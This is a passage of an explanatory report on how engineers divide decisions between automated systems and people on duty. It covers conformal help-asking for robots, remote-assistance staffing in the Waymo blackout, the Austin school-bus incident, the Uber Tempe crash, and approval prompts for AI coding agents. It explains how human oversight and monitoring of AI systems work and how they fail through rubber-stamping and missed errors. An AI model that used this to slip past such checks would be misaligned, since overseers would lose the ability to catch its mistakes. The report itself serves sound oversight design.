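4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose among the remaining options.
5. The person chooses the right one, or stops the robot if it is not there.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for choosing sets of answers that contain the right one at a specified rate. Suppose a hospital collects nine past requests and has someone mark the right option for each. The model gave the right options these probabilities:

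0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10

With N examples and a target success rate of 1 − ε, the software counts down the list to position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With nine examples and a target of 80%, this is the eighth position (10 × 0.8), so the threshold is 0.35. For a new request, the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to ward 5, 0.38 to ward 6 and 0.07 to everything else. Two options pass the threshold, so the robot asks a person. For another request, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. Only one option passes, so the robot acts without asking.

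If the hospital raises the target to 90%, the threshold drops to the ninth value, 0.10, and the robot asks about the second request too. Nine examples are too few for a target of 95%, which needs at least 19.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the new request comes from the same source as the nine examples, the probability of its right option is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being in the top eight and passing the threshold. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues use the lowest probability the model gave to a right option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

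They used 400 calibration examples, which took about 1.5 hours to label for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. So a robot that asks questions during operation still needs human input beforehand. The table shows two of their tests with real robots.

| Task | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often the robot asked | Completed tasks without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting three toy foods | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of runs | 38% |
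| Clearing up in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of runs | 51% |

KnowNo asked for help 14 percentage points less often than a simpler rule with the same rate of correct plans, measured per step in the first task and per run in the second, but it still asked a lot. When the researchers replaced the model with GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards certain letters, KnowNo still met its target for correct plans in the kitchen task but needed help in 86% of cases. With a worse model, KnowNo therefore still meets its target but takes up more of people's time.

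The target is an average over all requests, including those where a person helps. In the kitchen, 13% of plans were wrong and the robot acted without asking in 33% of runs. If all the wrong plans were among those runs, about two in five of its unassisted choices were wrong. A single target also means the same threshold applies regardless of the stakes, to a cup of tea and a vial of insulin alike, unless the hospital calibrates them separately and sets a higher target for the insulin.

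### Asking less often, and asking for the right kind of help

In the kitchen test, the robot sometimes planned a task correctly but failed to carry out the plan. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends the method to cover such failures. Their robot generates ten possible movement sequences, predicts the outcome of each and describes those outcomes in words. A second model compares the descriptions with the instruction, and "none of the above" is always an option. If only one movement sequence passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to take the controls, and engineers use the recording to improve the policy.

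Yuan and colleagues illustrate overconfidence with an instruction to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". If all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, the model tends to choose that hole confidently, even though the user might be left-handed. They therefore have the model list the instruction's possible meanings, with a probability for each, before it scores the movements. If it gives 80% to "right" and 20% to "left", the 20% goes to "none of the above" because none of the movements suits a left-handed user. That may be enough to trigger a question.

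In tests with a real robot arm, clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by a further 15% over a similar system without calibration. When the task was to put a cup in a bin, people intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when they decided when to take over and 16% when the robot asked whenever several versions of its policy disagreed. In a block-insertion task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. These rates count a question as a single step, so they would look less favourable in a hospital where every question interrupts a nurse. But they also leave out the effort of constantly watching the robot, which people have to do if they decide when to take over.

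*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduced the number of questions by retraining the language model. The model, Gemma3-1B, is small and was used to navigate and move objects in a simulated grid. Before retraining, it assigned high confidence to a wrong action at every decision in the test. Calibration then set the threshold so low that every action passed, so the system asked for help at every step.

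Ordinary training reduced the share of steps at which the model asked a question to 12.7%, with a target of 95%. Wang and colleagues then added a penalty for cases where a wrong action passes the threshold along with the right one, which reduced the share to 9.7%. Both versions completed 98.7% of missions correctly, but the penalty raised the share completed without any questions from 41% to 50%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model better at the task.

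### People who don't know what they want, or answer wrongly

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people answer correctly. In the kitchen test, the robot asked in 67% of runs. If people had given the wrong answer one time in ten, the share of correct plans would have fallen from 87% to between 80% and 82%. A designer can include an estimated error rate in the calculation, as in the off-switch game, but needs a way to estimate that rate. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant inferred people's biases as it worked and did better than one that ignored them. They also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour does not always reveal which choices come from a person's goals and which from their biases.

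Asking people about their preferences is less useful if they are still forming them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who chooses repeatedly among options and learns from the results, while a robot sees the choices but not the results. Suppose a ward sister knows that morning deliveries go well half the time. Evening deliveries would go well 70% of the time, but the first one goes badly, so she goes back to mornings. A robot that assumes she already knows which is better will keep scheduling mornings, and neither of them will learn that evenings are better.

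Chan and colleagues prove that a pair like this can get permanently stuck on the worse option. They suggest the robot try each option occasionally, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise follow the person's most frequent choice. This works if the person most often chooses whatever has gone best so far. They also found that some people who choose poorly alone are easy to help. If someone always repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one, the robot can tell exactly how each attempt went. This suggests that asking "How did the evening delivery go?" may be better than asking "When would you like deliveries?"

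*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that helps people without working out what they want. It acts to increase how much the person's actions affect what happens next, for example by moving an obstacle out of the way. This method worked better than earlier ones in simulated obstacle courses and in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. It could help a hospital robot choose where to park, but the robot would still need a person to tell it which ward needs the insulin.

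### Changed conditions and confident mistakes

Conformal prediction's guarantee no longer holds if new requests differ from the calibration examples. A hospital might calibrate its robot on weekday orders from pharmacists, then use it at night with agency nurses who have different names for the wards. For this reason, *INSIGHT* (2025), which trains a separate model to predict when a robot needs help, tests conformal triggers with moved and unfamiliar objects. Wang and colleagues kept the old threshold for 80 missions with a new layout and new objects. The robot still completed 98.1% correctly and asked for help at only 6% of steps. This is encouraging, but the missions were the same four types as before. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate whenever they change the robot's policy, and a hospital should also recalibrate when its wards or staff change substantially.

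Even a perfectly calibrated robot doesn't ask for help when it is confidently wrong. Suppose a patient moved to ward 6 this morning, but the model assigns 97% probability to ward 5. Only ward 5 passes the threshold, so the robot goes there without asking. A target success rate of 85% allows up to 15% of requests to fail, and those failures can include mistakes like this one. Options such as "none of the above" help only if the model assigns them enough probability. Inverse reward design has the same weakness, because the robot can become certain of a wrong objective if the right one isn't on its list of possibilities.

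People therefore still need to be able to stop the robot or take over without being asked. A hospital can also measure how often the robot is confidently wrong by checking a random sample of the deliveries it made without asking. If 10 out of 200 were wrong, the error rate on such deliveries is about 5%. If a correct delivery earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, each mistake leaves the robot 30 points worse off than a correct delivery would. Asking every time would then gain at most 1.5 points per delivery, so it would be worthwhile only if the penalty for asking were smaller than that.

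## Staffing and timing human help for machines in operation

Even when a machine sends sensible requests for help, someone must be free to answer them. In a hospital with one delivery robot, whoever is nearest can do it. A company with thousands of driverless cars has to decide how many people to put on duty before it knows when the cars will need help, and one problem can affect hundreds of cars at once. If a machine doesn't signal that it needs help, someone has to watch it, notice the problem and react in time, which people do badly when problems are rare.

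### How many machines one person can serve

In robotics, *fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood proposed in *Fan-out* that the best number is roughly the time a robot stays active divided by the time each interaction with it takes. If a delivery robot runs for nine minutes on average between requests for help, and each request takes a porter one minute, the fan-out is 9.

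A later paper, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014), defines the first quantity more strictly as *neglect time*, the time a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a set threshold. A robot may still be moving after its neglect time is up, but doing the job badly.

Dividing one time by the other ignores the chance that two robots need the porter at the same moment. A standard queueing model accounts for this. The table assumes one porter, with running and answering times that vary randomly around nine minutes and one minute.

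| Robots | Share of time the porter is busy | Average wait for the porter | Robots running, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| 8 | 71% | 1.3 minutes | 6.4 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 8.8 |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 10 minutes | 9.0 |

The porter can answer at most one request a minute, and each answer keeps a robot going for nine minutes, so the average number running can never exceed nine. Going from 10 robots to 20 adds only 1.5 running robots and makes each wait five times as long. Olsen and Wood saw a similar levelling off at about eight robots in a simulated search task, though they thought the number depended heavily on the task. The table also shows that the hospital can keep the average wait down to half a minute only if the porter spends about half the time waiting for requests.

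Measured intervention times can make fan-out look very high. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, an operator intervened for 42 seconds while a robot ran for 1,365 seconds on a test-tube task, and for 21 seconds out of 2,472 on a task with a disk. At those rates, ten robots would take up 31% of one operator's time on the first task and 8.5% on the second. These figures are estimates from single robots, and the paper warns that such averages don't limit how many robots need help at once or how long they wait. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) present a newer model that they found more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time.

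Managers can shorten waits without adding staff by changing the order of service. Suppose three robots are waiting, and their problems will take six, two and one minutes to fix. If the porter takes them in that order, they wait an average of 4.7 minutes for help to begin. If the porter goes from shortest to longest, the average is 1.3 minutes. Shortest-first is the wrong order, however, if the robot with the six-minute problem is blocking a fire door.

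The robots can also decide whether to join the queue. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes robots that weigh asking for help against the consequences of failing alone, and that cooperate to reduce the team's idle time. For example, when four others are waiting, a robot that might lose a minute by trying another lift should probably try it, but one that might spill medicines should wait for help.

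A hospital can prevent some queues for staff by choosing when to send its delivery robots. One of the dispatch rules that Siwek and Świetlicka simulated sends a robot only if nobody is waiting for staff and two mobile workers are idle for each stage of the delivery. Another rule allows a delay of three or ten minutes if using a robot is expected to save staff time. A taxi company has less control over when its cars will need help.

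### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, relies on *remote assistance*. Its cars drive themselves but can send a question to an agent elsewhere, who replies with advice. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sent a request for a human agent to confirm that it could go, and waited for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company had introduced these checks out of caution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

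Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its service. The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
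| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

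Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and crews had to collect it after the others. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so Waymo argues that the total doesn't measure its effect on traffic.

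People who tried to report stuck cars had to wait in a second queue. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. When a car blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire, a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told driverless-car companies to avoid the area.

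SFMTA identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that it can't use city records to separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout, and it thinks staff underreported incidents because they were busy. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, but the city recorded at least four.

Too few agents may not have been the only cause of the delay. Bryant Walker Smith, who writes about the law of automated driving, speculated soon afterwards that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate. Smith also noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the cars were blocking each other. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival might clear a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting for help. Agents would then need to consider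 how the cars block each other when deciding which request to answer first.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and he thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Smart Cities Dive (2025) quotes him as calling the failure "entirely foreseeable".

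At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo gave two reasons for the delay, according to The Voice of San Francisco. It said it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back were too optimistic. The first reason explains why Waymo didn't cancel trips that were under way, but not why it kept accepting new ones. The second is stronger, since suspending service for every short outage would often strand people needlessly. Still, by its own timeline, Waymo took 55 minutes to suspend service after the surge began. The car at the substation also suggests that a few problems started hours before the surge, though one blocked road may not have looked like a pattern at the time.

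Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars there more context and reduces the number of requests for remote help. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One person's instruction to the whole fleet can therefore replace hundreds of separate answers. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in cars' questions about dark signals.

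The change removes the agents' check as well as the queue for their help. Losing that check matters little if agents almost always answered "go", but more if they often spotted a cyclist or a police officer directing traffic. Waymo has not published how often agents told a car to stay where it was.

Information about power cuts also doesn't help with other disruptions, such as flooding. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

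### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. If every car were on the road, each could take up no more than 1.4 minutes of an agent's time per hour.

Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars ask for help or how long an answer takes, so the rates and times here are illustrative. At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. If each car asks every 30 minutes, 100 requests arrive per minute and cars hardly wait. If each car asks every 20 minutes, 150 arrive per minute, and the queue grows by ten requests a minute for as long as that rate continues.

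A car waiting for an answer doesn't usually send another question. If each car asks after every 20 minutes of driving, the queue stops growing at about 130 cars. At that point, another 70 are getting answers, and the 2,800 still driving send 140 requests a minute, which is as fast as requests are answered. Each car waits just under a minute, which is annoying but probably wouldn't block traffic across a city.

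A blackout has a much larger effect because it makes many cars ask more often at the same time. Suppose 800 cars are in the dark area, each asks after every two minutes of driving, and all 70 agents work only for them. The queue levels off when 280 cars are driving, 70 are getting answers and 450 are waiting for an agent, with an average wait of more than three minutes. Waymo would need at least 160 agents to prevent a lasting queue. If the cars had enough information to ask only once every eight minutes of driving, 70 agents would be more than enough.

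These figures exaggerate the number of cars, since the 829 in San Francisco passed through the area over 11 hours. They also leave out requests from other cities. But they show why average staffing is a poor guide to a blackout, and why reducing the number of questions can help more than doubling the staff would.

Jain told the city's supervisors that Waymo also analyses demand and can add agents during a surge. When they asked how many extra staff it had hired for this, its representative couldn't give a number, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). On-call staff also have to log on before stationary cars fill the junctions, because after that a correct answer from an agent may not be enough to get a car moving.

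Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both argue that robotaxi companies should meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports. SFMTA asks for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for exercises in which city agencies can test them. Such exercises would reveal more than a staffing figure because they can include hundreds of cars needing help at once.

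A California law gave companies until July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. This addresses the queue that kept dispatchers on hold, but it doesn't limit how long a car can wait for an agent, so a firefighter may quickly reach someone who still can't move the car. KQED reported that San Francisco's deputy fire chief told supervisors that remote operators sometimes fail to move the car, and crews then have to move it themselves.

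### What the companies disclose, and a wrong answer in Austin

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote agents. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, describes their replies from February and March.

All seven companies refused to say how often agents help their cars. This is the most serious gap, because nobody outside a company can judge its staffing without that figure. For Waymo, the number of agents sets an upper limit on requests. If answers take 30 seconds, 70 agents working without pause can handle about 1.4 million requests a week, or 3.5 for each of its 400,000 weekly rides. The true figure must be well below that if cars usually get a prompt answer, but it could be one request per ride or one every fifty rides.

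Waymo was the only company with agents overseas. Half of its remote workforce is in the Philippines, and those agents need a local driving licence instead of an American one. At most of the companies, agents only advise, but Tesla lets its agents drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

The average one-way signal delay ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, though Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote advice. Waymo's delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. That extra tenth of a second could matter to someone steering a car, but it is a small part of a wait that lasts for minutes.

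Every company also said that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's staff doubt this because of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. An agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus too, and nobody crashed.

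The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff can't explain this mistake. Markey's staff ask whether the agent had an American licence and whether a delay had left the agent with outdated information. The NTSB doesn't address either point in its preliminary account and has not yet determined the probable cause.

The incident is good evidence that a car can act on wrong advice, although one case can't show how often that happens. It also exposes a weakness in the companies' assurance. A car's software can reject advice to drive into a wall because its sensors detect the wall. But it requests help when it can't resolve a situation by itself, such as whether a stopped school bus is loading, and then it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

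Companies could have a second agent check before the car moves whenever the first says that the bus isn't loading. If the first agent says that it is loading, the car stays put and at worst holds up traffic, so no second check is needed. If each agent wrongly clears 2% of loading buses and their mistakes are independent, both would clear the same loading bus only 0.04% of the time. Their mistakes may not be independent, though, since both agents would see the same video. A second opinion on every question would also double the work of the 70 agents, so second opinions would be practical only for rare, dangerous cases.

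The problem affected more than one car and one agent. Austin's school district had reported several such incidents since the start of the school year. A month before this incident, Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update 3,067 vehicles. In November 2026, the federal road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

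### When the person has to notice the problem

Unlike the agent in Michigan, who received a question, the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, had to notice the danger unprompted. In its 2019 report on the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board described failures in the car's design and in its supervision.

The designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that the person would move into the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking hard at false alarms.

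The board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It also criticised Uber's supervision. The company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether drivers were paying attention.

These failures were connected because a design that discards information and delays braking is tolerable only if someone in the car is ready to brake. Uber relied on the driver to make up for what its engineers had left out, but it also removed the second person who might have noticed that the driver wasn't watching.

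The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that people in a driving simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. People generally react faster in an emergency, but not in a fifth of a second. An alert when the software first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact, would have given an attentive driver a reasonable chance to react. But if a car sounded an alert for every object it couldn't identify, the alerts would be constant, and drivers would probably learn to ignore them.

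The spread of those times matters more for design than their average. Ten seconds' warning would be enough for most drivers but not for the slowest, so the car needs a safe fallback if nobody responds, such as slowing down and pulling over. In San Francisco, a car that stopped to wait for an answer could become an obstacle, so stopping is safe only in a suitable place.

Attention also declines when people watch for something that seldom happens. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more double jumps after the first half-hour. Employers can shorten shifts and schedule more frequent breaks. Those measures might not have been enough in Tempe, where the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes. A second crew member or a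 camera that detected the driver's downward gaze would have addressed the driver's phone use more directly.

A system that asks for approval before each action keeps people involved, but they may start to approve without thinking. AI coding agents, which write and run software, often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

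A user who approves nearly every prompt may still be paying attention, as may a clerk who never overrules a credit score. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and a user refuses 70, those 70 could include all 10 harmful prompts or none of them. A company could find out how well users catch harmful prompts by adding some it knows to be harmful, like the faulty plans used in a trial of reviewers.

Users also seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each action to watching and intervening. This requires fewer approvals, but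 like a safety driver, the user has to notice a mistake before it does damage.

Users could take approval prompts seriously more easily if there were fewer of them and a larger share involved serious risks. If an agent sends 100 prompts a day and one is for a dangerous action, the user has to stay alert through 99 harmless ones. If software automatically approves 80 of the harmless ones, the user sees only 20 prompts, including the dangerous one. The user then depends on whoever wrote the rule for what counts as harmless.

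## Dividing human input between design and operation

The designers of a hospital delivery robot can settle each kind of decision in advance with a general rule, or leave individual cases to someone on duty. Neither approach suits every decision. The designers should settle in advance that the robot stops for a patient, but it may well need to ask the person on duty which patient gets the insulin.

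### Six questions about each decision

| Question | Settle it in advance if | Leave it to people during operation if |
|---|---|---|
| Can designers foresee the situation? | They can describe it and test the robot in it | They would recognise it only once it happened |
| How often does it arise? | Many times a day | A few times a year |
| How fast must the answer come? | Faster than a person can respond | Someone has time to look and think |
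| Can people undo a mistake? | Yes, at little cost | No, so someone should confirm first |
| Do users differ? | One answer suits nearly everyone | People want different things |
| Who knows best at that moment? | A specialist who won't be there, or the robot's sensors | Someone on the spot |

Speed is the first factor to consider because it can override all the others. If a patient steps out 1.5 metres in front of a robot moving at one metre per second, the robot has 1.5 seconds to stop. Even the fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed 1.9 seconds to take back control. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how the robot should respond, even if they know little about the patient.

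Designers can sometimes give people more time to review a decision by moving it earlier. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes this in air traffic management, where the main limit on capacity is how much airspace controllers can monitor on the day. Some researchers therefore work on distributing flights and controllers up to seven days ahead, when staff have plenty of time to review the software's recommendations. A hospital could likewise plan the next day's routine deliveries the evening before, so that staff can focus on urgent ones during the day. When a decision can't be made earlier, the software can sometimes warn staff earlier. For example, a power grid system covered in the paper raises an alarm early if it has little confidence in its next action.

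If there is time to ask a person, designers should next consider whether people can undo a mistake. A robot that brings the wrong blanket wastes a few minutes, so it can follow a rule and let the nurse send the blanket back. A patient who has received the wrong drug may not recover, so a nurse should confirm the drug before the robot hands it over. If a mistake would be permanent and there is no time to ask, designers should try to make it impossible, for example by limiting the robot's speed.

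Some parts of a decision are often easier to foresee than others. Natarajan and colleagues argue that automation works best in well-defined contexts and that people are most needed in contexts that are undefined or cannot be defined. They add that well-defined contexts usually sit within undefined ones. For example, checking whether two drugs interact is a well-understood part of making a diagnosis, though diagnosis as a whole is not well understood. Designers can use this distinction to split a decision between automation and people. Whether a robot should enter a room depends partly on whether the door is open, which a sensor can detect, and partly on whether a family is saying goodbye to someone, which a nurse should judge.

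When users have different preferences, the system doesn't always need to ask them each time. If people on ward 5 like the robot's arrival chime and people on ward 6 hate it, each ward can choose a setting once. This is still a priori input, but it comes from the people who have to listen to the chime.

The person with the best information may also be the busiest. A nurse knows which patient has just moved, but a hospital robot can look this up if the bed records are up to date. Designers should have the robot ask the nurse only for information that no record contains.

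For the decisions that remain, what matters most is how often they come up. Designers need to know the average rate to judge whether a rule is worth writing, and the rate in the busiest hour to judge whether staff could answer all the questions without a rule.

For the delivery robot, the procedure might give these results:

| Decision | What settles it | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for someone who steps out | No time to ask | Engineers program it |
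| Hand over a dangerous drug | A mistake may be permanent | A nurse confirms each time |
| Choose between two lifts | It comes up constantly and mistakes are cheap | A rule, which staff can override |
| Play the arrival chime | Wards differ | Each ward chooses a setting |
| Enter a room where a family has gathered | Only someone nearby can judge | The robot asks |

### When a rule pays for itself

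Suppose a hospital's robots ask staff the same kind of question 200 times a day, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Engineers would need 40 hours to build and test a rule that replaces these questions. Staff could give 4,800 answers in that time, so if the rule is as accurate as the staff, it would take 24 days to save as many hours as the engineers spent on it.

If the rule makes more mistakes than they do, the number of cases needed is

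B / (q − e × c)

where B is the time it takes to build the rule, q is the time one answer takes, e is the rule's extra error rate and c is the time an error costs. If the rule errs 0.5 percentage points more often and each error costs an hour, the extra errors cost an average of 18 seconds per case (0.005 × 3,600). The rule then saves only 12 seconds per case and needs 12,000 cases, or 60 days.

If each error wastes two hours, the rule's extra errors add 36 seconds per case. That is longer than staff took to answer the question, so the rule never recovers the time spent writing it and wastes more time the longer it runs. The rule saves time only if each error wastes less than one hour and 40 minutes. But staff get tired, and a rule may be more accurate than they are. If it errs 0.5 percentage points less often than they do and each error wastes an hour, it recovers the time spent writing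 it in 15 days.

The result depends heavily on how long the rule stays valid. If a hospital rearranges its wards every six weeks, a rule that needs 60 days to save as much effort as it took to design would never do so. A question that comes up only twice a day would take more than six years to reach 4,800 cases, even if the rule were perfect.

The calculation treats an engineer's hour and a nurse's hour as equal, and it leaves out the time robots spend waiting for answers. A hospital can correct for both by measuring in money instead of time and adding the cost of delay to q. Injuries are harder to include because staff time is a poor measure of harm to a patient. If a mistake could injure someone, the hospital should first decide whether a person must confirm the action, and only then consider the cost of confirmation.

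### Combining rules with people's choices

A rule doesn't have to cover every case. Suppose each error wastes two hours, so a rule covering every case would never save as much time as it took to write. If most of its extra errors come from a tenth of cases, such as deliveries to wards where patients have recently changed beds, the robot could ask a person about those cases and follow the rule in the other 90%. This would save an average of 27 seconds of answering per case. If the questions prevented four-fifths of the extra errors, the rest would waste an average of 7.2 seconds per case. The rule would then save 19.8 seconds per case overall and make up for the time spent writing it in about 36 days, provided that the exception took little extra time to write.

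This arrangement depends on the robot recognising an exception. When it does, how it asks for human input also matters. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool used in the control room of a high-voltage grid operator. It gives staff evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, which is meant to keep them from trusting it too much or too little.

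Designers can also set hard limits and leave the decisions within them to the people operating the system. For example, engineers might fix the robot's top speed beside beds and the areas it must never enter, while staff choose any route and order of deliveries that respects those limits. Staff don't have to consider whether an unusual route could make the robot go too fast, because the speed limit applies on every route. However, nobody on duty can lift a hard limit when it is wrong. The speed limit would slow even a robot carrying adrenaline to a cardiac arrest, so the hospital would need another way to deliver it. This is a reason to keep such limits few and reserve them for preventing serious harm.

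In a third combination, the system asks people questions during operation and engineers turn the common ones into rules, much as Waymo did for dark traffic signals after the San Francisco blackout. A hospital could review its robots' questions every month to find those that staff nearly always answer the same way. Staff may keep giving the same wrong answer, especially if they have stopped thinking about the question, so someone should check a sample of answers before engineers write the rule.

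The robot should also keep asking in a few randomly chosen cases, in case conditions change. With 200 cases a day, asking in 2% of them takes two minutes of staff time a day. If a change in the building suddenly makes the rule wrong one time in ten, these questions will reveal the first mistake after two and a half days on average. By then the robot will have made about 50 wrong decisions, which is acceptable for choosing a lift but not for handing over a drug.

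### How to test a new division

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist can show that the robot has a stop button, but not whether a porter will press it in time.

An easy first step is to run the new rule silently, so that staff still answer the questions while the software records what the rule would have done. But small differences in accuracy take a long time to detect. If staff are wrong in 1% of cases and the rule in 1.5%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the hospital needs about 7,700 cases, or 39 days of questions, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. For yes-or-no questions, the hospital need only investigate the 190 or so cases where the staff and the rule disagree,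 because the others don't affect the difference.

A silent test can't show how people will behave once the rule takes over. They may stop checking deliveries, or override the rule out of habit. Natarajan and colleagues consider it essential, when a person is in charge, to measure how each part of the system affects the final result. A hospital could compare the share of patients who received the right item on time with staff alone, the rule alone, and the two together. If the combination does no better than the rule alone, the staff's part takes time without improving deliveries.

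The trial should also examine whether the overseers can do their job. Chiodo and colleagues draw on work by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an effective overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement and the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. A hospital can test self-control by having a new porter supervise a faulty delivery while a manager insists it is urgent.

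After the change, managers will probably look at how often staff intervene. This figure is misleading without the number of errors that staff missed. The table shows two possible outcomes for 1,000 deliveries:

| | Before the change | After, outcome A | After, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty deliveries | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Corrected by staff | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Missed by staff | 10 | 4 | 34 |
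| Intervention rate | 4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The intervention rate falls equally whether the robot makes fewer mistakes (outcome A) or makes as many as before and staff have stopped noticing them (outcome B). The hospital can find out which has happened by checking 200 deliveries in which nobody intervened. It would find about seven mistakes in outcome B, but probably one or none in outcome A.

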